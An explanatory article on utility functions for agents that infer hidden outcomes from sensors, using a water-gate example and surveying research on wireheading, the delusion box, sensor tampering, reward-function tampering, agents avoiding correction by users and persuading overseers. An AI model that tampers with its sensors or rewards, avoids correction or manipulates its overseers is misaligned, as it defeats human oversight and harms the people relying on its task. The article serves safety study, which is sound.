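# Designing utility functions for agents that infer unobserved outcomes from sensor data

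## What does it mean for an agent to value something it cannot see?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that an agent can prefer the actions with the higher expected number. An agent is anything that takes in information through sensors and acts on its surroundings, such as a person, a robot or a program that runs a pumping station. Agents work towards many outcomes that their sensors cannot observe. A waterworks is meant to provide a town with clean drinking water, but its controller has only gauges, lamps and laboratory results, all of which can be wrong. The controller's designer has to work out how a utility function that scores the water itself can guide a machine that has access only to these readings.

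Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the everyday example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually cannot see the result when it happens, and may never see it. She still cares about that person's life, not just the receipt for her donation, and she acts on her beliefs about what the money does. Any agent that values something its sensors cannot detect is in her position. Kosoy contrasts Alice's situation with classical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that it perceives on every round.

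Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a smaller example. A designer wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed of the room and a signal from a person who presses a button on seeing an apricot. The designer's goal concerns what is on the plate, and the video and the button signal are evidence of that.

### Sensors and hidden states

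An agent repeatedly receives an observation, which is the data from its sensors, and chooses an action. The action changes the world to some degree, and the resulting state of the world produces the next observation. A hidden state is a fact about the world that the agent does not observe and must infer.

An agent's observations may not reveal the hidden state, because they can be ambiguous or noisy. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot navigating an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and many places look alike. Even a sensor that measures the right quantity directly is noisy. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque give the example of a robot whose distance sensor reads 3.1 metres. The robot should now believe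 more strongly that it is 3.1 metres from the wall, but it may not be, and it may need several readings before it can rely on the figure. Its motors are also inexact, so an attempt to move 0.7 metres may carry it 0.8.

To use a reading, the agent needs a sensor model, which is its beliefs about how likely each reading is in each hidden state. But the agent wants to know how likely each state is given the reading, and the two probabilities can be very different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), about 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were aged 75 or over, but only about 8% of Americans aged 75 or over died that year. Bayes' rule converts one kind of probability into the other.

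### The water gate

Suppose an agent controls a gate that can release water to a distant town or hold it back. The agent cannot see the water. From past experience, it assigns a prior probability (its probability before any sensor reading) of 0.8 to the water being clean and 0.2 to it being contaminated. A lamp at the gate shows green 95% of the time when the water is clean and 10% of the time when it is contaminated. Otherwise it shows red. Releasing clean water is worth +10, releasing contaminated water is worth −100, and holding the water back is worth 0 in either case.

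Multiplying each prior by the matching entry in the sensor model gives the probability of every combination of water and lamp. For example, clean water with a green lamp has probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

| | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Contaminated | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The lamp is therefore green with probability 0.78. Once the agent sees green, only the green column still matters, and the probability of clean water is that column's clean share:

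P(clean given green) = 0.76 / 0.78 ≈ 0.974

P(clean given red) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.182

These are the posteriors, the probabilities after the reading. Written out in full, the calculation for green is Bayes' rule for two hypotheses:

P(clean given green) = P(clean) × P(green given clean) / [P(clean) × P(green given clean) + P(contaminated) × P(green given contaminated)]

Physicians use the same formula to interpret diagnostic tests. They would say that the lamp, as a test for clean water, has a sensitivity of 95% (it marks 95% of clean water as clean) and a specificity of 90% (it marks 90% of contaminated water as contaminated).

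The calculation is quicker with odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation. The prior odds that the water is clean are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. A green reading is 9.5 times as likely when the water is clean as when it is contaminated (0.95 / 0.10), a number called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 38 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.974. A red reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18, which lowers the odds to 2 to 9.

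### When to open the gate

A probability does not tell the agent what to do until it meets the stakes. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, combines them by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. If p is the agent's probability that the water is clean, the expected utility of release is

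10 × p − 100 × (1 − p) = 110p − 100

Holding has an expected utility of 0, so releasing is better only when 110p exceeds 100, that is, when p is above about 0.91.

Without the lamp, the agent's probability stays at its prior of 0.8, where release has an expected utility of −12, so the agent holds. A green lamp raises the probability to 0.974, and the agent releases. A red lamp lowers it to 0.182, and the agent holds. The lamp is valuable because an agent with it opens the gate 78% of the time, while an agent without it never does.

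At a probability of 0.8, clean water is four times as likely as contaminated water, but the right choice is still to hold. An agent that treated the most probable state as certain would open the gate and lose 12 on average. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the most probable state may be a plausible basis for action in some cases, but that an agent must account for its uncertainty to act well in general.

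Medicine arrived at this kind of threshold decades ago. Pauker and Kassirer derived it for physicians in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula for a doctor who must decide whether to treat with no further tests available:

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating a patient who does not. For the gate, clean water corresponds to the disease and releasing the water corresponds to treatment, so B is 10, H is 100, and the threshold is 1/1.1, the same 0.91. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so multiplying every utility by seven would not change the gate's behaviour.

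Kaelbling and colleagues use almost the same stakes in a well-known puzzle. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a reward worth +10 and the other a tiger worth −100. With one action left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% confident that the reward is behind it. This threshold is slightly lower than the gate's because the alternative to opening a door, listening for the tiger, is worth −1, while holding the water is worth 0.

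The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to expected utility: infinite or unbounded values, goods that no common scale can compare, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. The first three do not apply to the water gate example, which has finite utilities on one scale and exact probabilities. Aversion to risk could apply, because a town council might refuse a 1 in 39 chance of contaminated water even when releasing the water has the higher expected utility and the council agrees that −100 is a fair figure for the harm.

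### Three ways to get the gate wrong

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the usual view is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values completely determine what it chooses. An agent that depends on a sensor has beliefs of two kinds, about the world and about the sensor. The designer of the gate therefore has three things to supply: the prior about the water, the sensor model of the lamp, and the stakes. In terms of odds, the agent should release the water if

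prior odds × likelihood ratio > harm / benefit

For a green lamp, the left side is 4 × 9.5 = 38 and the right side is 100 / 10 = 10. That leaves a fair margin, but a large enough error in any of the three would eliminate it. With the other figures unchanged, a green lamp would no longer justify release if the prior probability of clean water were below about 0.51 (after a flood upstream, say), if the lamp showed green for more than 38% of contaminated water, or if the utility of contaminated water in the town were below −380.

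Different evidence bears on the prior, the sensor model and the utilities. Records of the river's past quality inform the prior. An engineer can check the sensor model by running water of known quality past the lamp and counting how often it shows green. Neither the records nor the test can show how bad it is for a town to drink contaminated water, so that figure has to come from the people who would bear the harm, or from someone entitled to speak for them. The sensor model is often the easiest to agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayes' theorem makes the general point that people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis is can still agree on how strongly it predicts the data, and can then trace any remaining dispute to their priors.

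A single bad outcome does not show which input was wrong, or whether any was. Even with all three inputs exactly right, 1 release in 39 will send contaminated water to the town, because contaminated water accounts for 0.02 of the 0.78 probability of a green lamp. One poisoning is therefore weak evidence of a design error. If one in ten releases went wrong over a long run, that would be strong evidence of an error in the prior or the sensor model, but it would not show whether the stakes were set correctly.

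The designer also needs to keep probabilities and utilities separate. The medical threshold assumes that they are independent, so that an outcome's value doesn't depend on how likely it is. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how easily this assumption fails in practice. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding a new clot, which is also the harm that treatment is meant to prevent, so a careless analysis counts the same event once as a probability and again as a utility. A designer who distrusts the lamp might make a similar mistake with the gate by raising the penalty for contaminated water from 100 to 400 as a safety margin. If the sensor model already allows for the lamp's errors, this counts them twice, and the gate never opens, since 38 is less than 40. It is better to account for doubts about the lamp in the sensor model, because the inflated penalty would also stay in place after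 someone installed a better lamp.

### Many decisions in a row

The gate as described involves one reading and one choice. Most real agents act repeatedly in a world that changes, partly because of what they do. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which AI took over from operations research. It has six parts, given here with their counterparts at the gate:

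- a set of states (the water is clean or contaminated);
- a set of actions (release or hold);
- a set of observations (green or red);
- transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the present state and the action (how today's water quality and today's choice affect tomorrow's water);
- observation probabilities, the chance of each reading given the state and the action (the sensor model);
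- a utility for each action in each state, which this literature calls a reward (+10, −100 and 0).

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached that state. The agent also needs a starting probability for each state.

At every step the agent holds a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world. It updates the belief state with Bayes' rule, after first working out where its last action is likely to have taken the world. In the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues, b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of then observing o. The new probability of s′ is

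b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o given a and b)

where the sum runs over all the old states s, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

They illustrate the rule with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and it is the only square the agent can recognise. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of the others. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into the wall at either end leaves the agent where it is. After the agent moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has seen nothing distinctive, yet it is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, because it would probably have reached the goal if it had started on square 1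 or 2. A correctly computed belief state holds everything in the agent's history that bears on where it is now, so remembering more would not improve its choices.

Nothing in this model requires the agent to perceive its utility. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook section *Decision Processes*, say explicitly that the agent need not observe the reward directly, since rewards sometimes come to light only in retrospect. (Their shorter definition, earlier in the same section, does give the agent access to its past rewards, so the convention varies even within one text.) When the agent plans, it replaces the unseen utility with an average over its belief state:

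ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the utility of action a in state s. The expected utility of release at the gate is again 10p − 100(1 − p).

Kaelbling and colleagues concede that the formula may look strange, because it seems to let an agent score well just by believing it is in a good state. They answer that the agent forms its beliefs from a correct model of the world and its sensors, so its probabilities match the true ones and the average it computes is the true expected utility. This answer depends on the model being correct. If the lamp in fact showed green for half of all contaminated water, an agent with the original sensor model would still put its probability of clean water at 0.974 after a green lamp. The true probability would be about 0.88, too low to justify opening the gate, but the agent would open it anyway.

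## Should utility depend on what the agent observes or on the state of the world?

In the water gate example, the utilities apply to the water. This makes them world-based utilities, which depend on hidden states as the agent's model represents them. A designer could instead use an observation-based utility, which depends only on the readings, for example by giving the controller 1 point for every hour the lamp is green and 0 for every hour it is red. The controller could then read its score directly, without priors or a sensor model.

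If the only way to turn the lamp green is to clean the water, both designs favour much the same behaviour. They favour different behaviour once the controller can affect the lamp. Suppose it can slide a strip of green film over the bulb, which is tampering because it changes the reading without changing the water. A controller that collects points for green light gets a full score while the film stays on, but one that values clean water in the town gains nothing from the film. It also loses its only source of information, because a lamp that is always green leaves the probability of clean water at the prior of 0.8, which is too low to open the gate.

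### Utility functions over whole histories

Reinforcement learning in its strict form uses an observation-based utility, because the reward is part of what the agent observes. The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it precisely describes a perfect reward maximiser. *Universal agents and utility functions* likens AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen, which the agent tries to make as high as possible by any means available but cannot connect to any pattern in the environment.

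In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong design for very capable agents. People can reward an agent for producing what they want, but its goal is still the reward, and a capable enough agent may find another way to get it. The agent can compare possible futures only by the rewards they contain, so whether the people in those futures are well or ill affects its choice only if it changes the rewards.

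Dewey's alternative starts from the interaction history, the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. The designer gives the agent a utility function U that assigns a number to every possible history h, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h given the past and the action) × U(h)

where the sum runs over all the histories that might follow. Dewey calls this agent an observation-utility maximizer. It applies U itself when it plans, so no score has to arrive from outside.

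The change matters when the agent can interfere with whatever produces its score. Suppose a program on a second computer calculates the gate controller's reward. A reward maximizer predicts the program's output and may find that rewriting the program gives the highest output. An observation-utility maximizer applies its present function to each possible future, including those in which it rewrites the function, so rewriting it adds no utility. The history also contains the agent's actions, so U can give a low score to "slide the film over the lamp, then see green" and a high score to "see green" without the film. A reward that depends on the lamp alone would be the same in both cases.

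Every agent fits the form, though. An early version of Dewey's paper proves this by defining, for any agent, a utility function that assigns 1 to each history in which all the actions are the ones that agent would have taken, and 0 to every other history. A maximiser of this function behaves exactly like the original agent, even if that agent is a gate that opens every Tuesday whatever the lamp shows. Critics object that such a function adds nothing to the original agent, because finding out which action scores 1 requires running that agent. The construction still shows that choosing this form rules out no behaviour, so the form alone guarantees nothing about how an agent behaves.

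Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use much the same idea in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to show that a reward function over histories can prevent sensor tampering. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a designer can reward only the histories that follow it. In their toy grid world, where the agent should push diamonds into a goal area, this function rewards the agent only if it takes one step up, then moves right, then stops. They concede that this has little practical use, since anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the behaviour directly. A good function over histories exists, but the designer still needs a way to tell good histories from bad ones.

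### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also from 2011, Ring and Orseau analysed what agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They divided the environment into an inner environment, which represents the real world, and a "delusion box" between it and the agent. Each of the agent's actions consists of an act in the inner environment and a program for the box. The box runs this program on the observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The box can represent any means of falsifying an input, such as the film over the lamp.

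Ring and Orseau compared four agents, all modelled on AIXI but with different utility functions.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal |
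| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Produces a sequence it can always predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing from the output of a program it wrote itself. It has to let real observations through to rule out more environments.

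For the reward-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau derive a condition under which it is certain to use the box. Let p be the agent's probability that a box exists, and r the reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Using the box brings a reward of 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not, so it is worth at least p. Leaving it alone brings r if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box if

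p > pr + (1 − p)

which rearranges to p(2 − r) > 1, or

p > 1 / (2 − r)

The lamp at the water gate is green 78% of the time, so a controller that gets 1 point for green and 0 for red has an r of 0.78. It will use the film once its probability that the film works exceeds 1/1.22, or about 0.82. This threshold is lower for an agent that scores worse without the film, falling to about 0.56 when r is 0.2. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the confidence it needs.

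The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the best possible outcome for honest behaviour and the worst possible outcome for a failed attempt to cheat. If the controller loses nothing when the film fails, any probability of success above zero makes trying it worthwhile. The goal-seeking agent can also have a very low threshold, since each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If a real solution takes ten steps and a fake one takes three, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box existing.

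The agents lose different amounts of information when they delude themselves. The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can still observe everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so can no longer see the world. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that shares its sensors with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs the information to plan, but that this reason disappears if the reward function has its own sensor.

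An agent with a constant reward of 1 may not be harmless, because it may still act to protect its code. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code, and argue that in a simple case of this kind the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The delusion box already supplies the maximum reward, so all the agent has left to do is protect itself so that it can keep operating the box.

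Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", because not all of them have full proofs. The results also apply only to agents that by definition maximise future reward. A system trained with rewards may end up pursuing something else, so the argument does not show that every such system would use the box.

### Computing utility from a model

A knowledge-seeking agent would leave the lamp alone, but it would be a poor choice for running a waterworks because it would value information about the water more than clean water. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a remedy for agents with ordinary goals. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model. If the model allows several hidden states, the agent averages utility over them, as the gate controller does.

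Hibbard takes his own motives as a guide. While writing, he can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as his model of the world represents them, so he would avoid a delusion that kept him from knowing how they were. He might still watch a film, because what he saw would update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

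His main example has three hidden variables, each either true or false. Call them x, y and z. At every step:

- x becomes true if exactly one of y and z was true at the previous step, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value;
- y takes the value x had at the previous step;
- z takes the value y had at the previous step.

The agent has one sensor for x and one for z. It also has a switch, the delusion box in this example, that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses. At each step, the agent guesses the value of y, which it never observes, and gets a utility of 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. Its actions don't affect x, y or z.

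The agent has to learn these rules during a training period. Apart from occasional random flips, the readings usually repeat every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in a seven-step pattern, so there must be at least one more variable. When the agent switches to fake readings for a few steps and then back, the pattern usually continues as if nothing had happened, so the agent can infer that the real variables are separate from its readings. Hibbard wrote a program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rule, written in two equivalent ways, reproduced the pattern. After training, the agent's utility function identifies y in the learned model as "the environment variable that is not observed".

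Hibbard then proves that the agent will leave the switch off. Its expected utility at each step is the probability that its guess is right, which is 0.5 if it has no information about y and rises as its probability for y gets closer to 0 or 1. With fake readings it would have to predict y from old observations, and the random flips would make those predictions less and less accurate. The agent can predict this from its model, so it expects lower utility if it turns the switch on.

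The rules also determine how much the agent would lose. Since y is the previous value of x, an agent with accurate sensors always knows y and scores 1 at every step. After one step of fake readings, it would have to predict x instead of seeing it, and its next guess would be right with probability 0.99. After 70 such steps, its guesses would be right only about 72% of the time, and they would eventually be no better than chance. A single fake reading would do little harm, but it would bring the agent no benefit. By contrast, an agent that earned utility whenever a sensor displayed "true" would use the switch immediately.

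In Hibbard's second example, the utility depends on a variable that the sensor does show. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent must predict it one step ahead. With accurate readings, the agent is right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. With permanently fake readings, the average falls to 0.5. Here too the agent does not tamper with its sensor, because its model represents the variable and the reading separately, even though they normally agree.

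Hibbard points out that his result is compatible with Ring and Orseau's, because their agents' utility depends only on observations, while his agent's also depends on its actions. At the water gate, a green lamp raises the probability of clean water to 0.974 if the controller has left the lamp alone, but the probability stays at 0.8 if the controller has just covered the lamp with green film. The reading is the same in both cases, so the controller can tell them apart only by the record of its actions.

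### How far the proof goes

Hibbard's agent has two reasons not to tamper with its sensors. First, fake readings would not increase its utility, because its utility depends on its model of the environment. The same should hold for any agent of this design with an accurate model of its sensors. Second, tampering would deprive the agent of information it needs. This reason depends on Hibbard's example, in which the agent earns utility by matching a guess to a hidden variable that sometimes changes unpredictably, so it needs ongoing sensor data.

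In many tasks, though, the agent can stop needing its sensors. An agent that has to seal a contaminated well permanently may have no further use for its camera once it is sure that the seal will hold. Even at the gate, the controller has no use for the lamp after a flood so bad that a green reading would not justify release. In these cases the agent has no reason to fake its readings, but it also has no reason to protect its sensors, and it might switch them off to save a little electricity. Hibbard himself recognises one such case, in which an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it.

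Hibbard acknowledges that he offers examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues make the same criticism and study a more general form of the idea, in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as its input. The agent could then tamper in a new way, by changing the model that produces its beliefs. Suppose the belief state (0.9, 0.1) means "90% clean" in one model, but a later model lists the same probabilities in the opposite order. A reward function written for the old order would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

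Everitt and colleagues show that a designer can remove an agent's incentive to influence its model by having it plan as though it will keep using the current one. They assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, the method prevents sensor tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it is making progress, since its beliefs can't contain information that its history lacks.

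An agent needs an accurate model in any case. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that agents with bad models will have much simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true, but an agent can have a good model of almost everything and still be wrong about one sensor. If the gate controller did not know that the film was green, it would mistake the film's colour for evidence of clean water.

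### Can an agent choose only between its own experiences?

According to one philosophical argument, world-based utility is impossible because the outside world can affect people's decisions only by affecting their minds, so the input to a utility function must be a state of mind. On this view, people can choose only between the experiences they expect to have, so someone who says they would die to save others must expect enormous satisfaction in their last moments. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, calls this position perception-determined utility and argues against it.

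His answer is based on how planning works. A planner imagines several possible futures, each with its own world and future self, all within the planner's present mind. The planner can score each future by the pleasure of the imagined self, but can equally score it by the number of people alive in the imagined world, or by how many of them have ice cream. Both methods satisfy the standard consistency axioms of expected utility theory. The argument for perception-determined utility rests on a confusion between the mind doing the calculation and the future minds it imagines.

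A commenter on de Blanc's post imagines that your best friend is dying and you must choose one of two pills. Pill A cures your friend but convinces you for the rest of your life that he is dead. Pill B lets him die but convinces you that he has recovered and moved far away, and it gives you occasional hallucinations of pleasant conversations with him. The commenter presumes that you would choose pill A, which would make no sense if you cared only about your future experiences. The case shows that people can have preferences about the world, but it doesn't show that they should.

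Another commenter objects that an agent has only its sense data and internal state to work with, so it must reconstruct the world from these before it can apply a world-based utility function. Any world-based utility that an agent can calculate is therefore a special case of a perception-based one. This is mathematically correct if the agent's record of its own actions counts as part of the data. For example, the gate controller's probability that the water is clean depends on the lamp and on what the controller has done to it.

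De Blanc's point still counts against perception-determined utility despite the objection, because it is about how the agent scores a future. The person choosing between the pills already knows that pill A saves the friend, whatever they will believe later. They can score the future using what they know now rather than what their deluded future self will believe.

### Judging tampering by the current utility function

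An agent can also score a future by what it values now, whatever it would come to value later. Hibbard illustrates this with methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would change his motives, so that he no longer valued his health or his wife. He judges that future by his current motives, so he avoids the drug. Researchers call the opposite behaviour wireheading, after experiments in 1954 in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate the reward centres of their brains and neglected to eat.

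Everitt and colleagues call the general method current-reward-function optimisation, and credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing it in 2007. An ordinary reward maximiser scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in force at the time. If the agent can change its reward function, it has an incentive to install one that always gives the maximum. Under Schmidhuber's method, the agent scores every future state with the function it has when it makes the decision. In symbols, if S is the state at time t and θ stands for the settings of the reward function, the agent at time k maximises

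Σ R(S at time t; θ at time k)

instead of

Σ R(S at time t; θ at time t)

Suppose the gate controller could change the utility of releasing contaminated water from −100 to +10. It would then open the gate every time. Under its current utilities, always opening the gate scores −12 per decision, which is worse than holding the water back, so the controller doesn't make the change.

The method also has a drawback, which Everitt and colleagues demonstrate in their grid world. The designers intend the agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two squares that change the reward for rocks and for diamonds. An ordinary reward maximiser uses these squares to make both objects valuable and then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function,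 and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, does not tamper with the function. However, it avoids the user, which prevents the correction, and collects rocks.

To avoid this, the agent can plan as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions, even though the user may change it. It then has no reason to prevent the correction. In the grid world, it neither avoids the user nor touches the two squares, and it collects diamonds as intended. Which version is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to correct it.

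Both versions rely on assumptions that can fail. For example, they assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people can inspect the function, and the agent could then have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls the incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward the "easy problem" of wireheading, because judging plans with the current utility function removes it. The incentive to fool a sensor remains. In Demski's example, an agent learns to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images. Without changing its utility function, it can get a high score by playing a video of a bridge under construction in front of its camera. If the utility function instead evaluates the agent's model of the world, the agent can reject the video because it knows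 that no one has built a bridge. A designer therefore has to protect the utility function and the sensors separately, and Everitt and colleagues show that a single agent can both judge plans with its current utility function and define utility over its world model.

The "hard problem" arises when the agent has to learn what people want from the people themselves. For example, the gate controller might ask the town council how bad contaminated water would be. If its utility depends on the council's answer, it can increase its utility by persuading the council that contamination is harmless, without changing its sensors or code. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* suggests testing such designs by imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains and asking whether pressing it would have positive expected utility.

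Holding to the current utility function doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that is still learning what to value needs to be open to correction. The same post gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. It has one utility function for each case and considers them equally likely. If it judges the future by an even mixture of the two, going to either place has the same value, so it has no reason to accept a small loss of utility to find out where the customer is. To act sensibly, it has to take into account what its utility function will be once it knows.

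Dewey proposed the value learner, which assigns a probability to each of several possible utility functions and updates those probabilities from its history. Everitt and colleagues analyse a related design in which people's feedback is evidence about an intended reward function that the agent can't alter. If the feedback affects the agent's rewards only by informing its choices, the agent's only incentive is to make the feedback more informative. Such a controller would gain nothing by misleading the council, provided it recognised that the council's altered opinion was worthless as evidence. But it can't learn from experience how to weigh the council's statements, because it never observes the intended reward function. The designer has to specify in advance how the statements relate to that function, much as an engineer has to supply a sensor model for the lamp, but has no equivalent of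 testing the lamp with water of known quality.

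## How much should a sensor reading count?

At the water gate, a green lamp has no value in itself. It matters because it makes clean water more probable, and only if the controller might act on that. A utility function for the gate should therefore score a reading and an action together. It takes the utility of each hidden state that the reading may indicate, multiplies it by that state's posterior probability, and adds up the results. Hibbard writes this probability-weighted utility as

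u(h) = Σ P(z given h) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, z is a possible history of hidden states, and the sum runs over every z that the agent's model allows. When the utility depends on a single true-or-false fact, only two terms remain:

u(h) = P(clean given h) × u(h, clean) + P(contaminated given h) × u(h, contaminated)

For releasing the water, the scores are

green: (0.76 / 0.78) × 10 − (0.02 / 0.78) × 100 = 7.18

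red: (0.04 / 0.22) × 10 − (0.18 / 0.22) × 100 = −80.0

Holding the water scores 0 after either reading. Subtracting the red score from the green one shows how much the colour of the lamp should count when the controller considers a release:

[P(clean given green) − P(clean given red)] × [u(clean) − u(contaminated)] = 0.7925 × 110 = 87.2

The second factor, 110, is how many points better off the town is if the released water is clean. The first factor is the share of those points that the reading counts for. A perfect lamp's reading would count for all 110 points because it would move the probability from 0 to 1, while the reading of a lamp unrelated to the water would count for none.

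The share also depends on the controller's prior. If the prior probability of clean water were 0.99, the same lamp would produce posteriors of 0.999 and 0.846, and the gap between its readings would shrink to 16.8 points. So a designer can't give a sensor a fixed weight based on its error rates alone.

### Averaging out the hidden variables

The scores for the gate form a small table with one number for each combination of reading and action. A controller could look up its choices in that table without representing the water, and it would behave exactly like one that worked through the probabilities each time.

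The same holds for any utility function u that depends on observations, actions and hidden variables, as long as the averages exist. The agent can define a new function

U(observations, actions) = expected value of u, given those observations and actions

When the agent plans, it has seen only some of the observations. It can compute a plan's expected utility in one step by averaging u over everything it doesn't know. It can also use two steps, first averaging u over the hidden variables for each complete record of observations and actions, which gives U, and then averaging U over the records that might follow. By the law of total expectation, u and U give every plan the same expected utility, so they lead to the same choices.

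Nobody can therefore tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has preferences about the water or about records of lamps and gates. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that sorts utility functions by their inputs, notes that many toy agents could count as valuing either their observations or their environment, because each observation corresponds to exactly one state.

The dispute over observation-based and world-based utility is therefore about where the numbers come from. A computable world-based utility can be rewritten as a function of the agent's history, but the rewritten function looks nothing like "1 point for every hour the lamp is green". Its values of 7.18 and −80 come from a prior, a sensor model and a judgement about contaminated water. A designer who starts from the world can use these to work out the values.

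A utility function over states of the world is also more compact than one over histories of actions and readings. With two actions and two readings, each round has 4 possible combinations, so a table listing a utility for every 20-round history would need about 1.1 trillion entries. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function over histories can capture any task that one over beliefs can, but that a belief state conveniently summarises a long history.

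The rewritten function can also go out of date. If an engineer installs a better lamp, every entry that depended on the old one is wrong. With a world-based utility, the +10 and −100 stay the same and only the sensor model has to be updated. The utilities need to change only if the town's needs do.

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) describe a practical version of this problem in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*. Some learning methods predict future observations from past ones without explicit hidden states. An agent can use such a model to plan for rewards that were among its observations during training, but it must relearn the model if its goal changes. Their method recovers explicit states, though it can't distinguish some states that produce each reading with the same probability. In their experiments, they could use the recovered model to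 plan for goals they specified after training.

Replacing a hidden reward with its expected value poses a further problem for an agent that is still learning. Kosoy notes in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* that this replacement preserves expected utility but not regret, which is how far the agent falls short of a reference agent that knows the true environment.

### Why the score has to depend on actions

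The rewritten utility function needs the agent's actions as well as its observations. With green film over the lamp, a green reading leaves the probability of clean water at 0.8, so the same colour leads to a different score:

| What the controller did | Reading | P(clean) | Score for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the lamp alone | Green | 0.974 | 7.18 |
| Left the lamp alone | Red | 0.182 | −80.0 |
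| Covered the lamp with green film | Green | 0.800 | −12.0 |

Suppose the designer instead fixes the score for "green, then release" at 7.18, whatever happened to the lamp. A controller that leaves the lamp alone and opens the gate only on green averages 0.78 × 7.18 = 5.6 points per decision. A controller that uses the film gets a green reading every time and scores 7.18. Tampering therefore earns an extra 1.58 points per decision, while the true expected utility falls from 5.6 to −12. The designer calculated the fixed score correctly, but on the assumption that the lamp was uncovered.

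Hibbard gives a related reason for including actions. His proof that his example agent avoids delusion requires the agent to account for its own loss of sight when it compares plans, and it couldn't do this if actions were left out.

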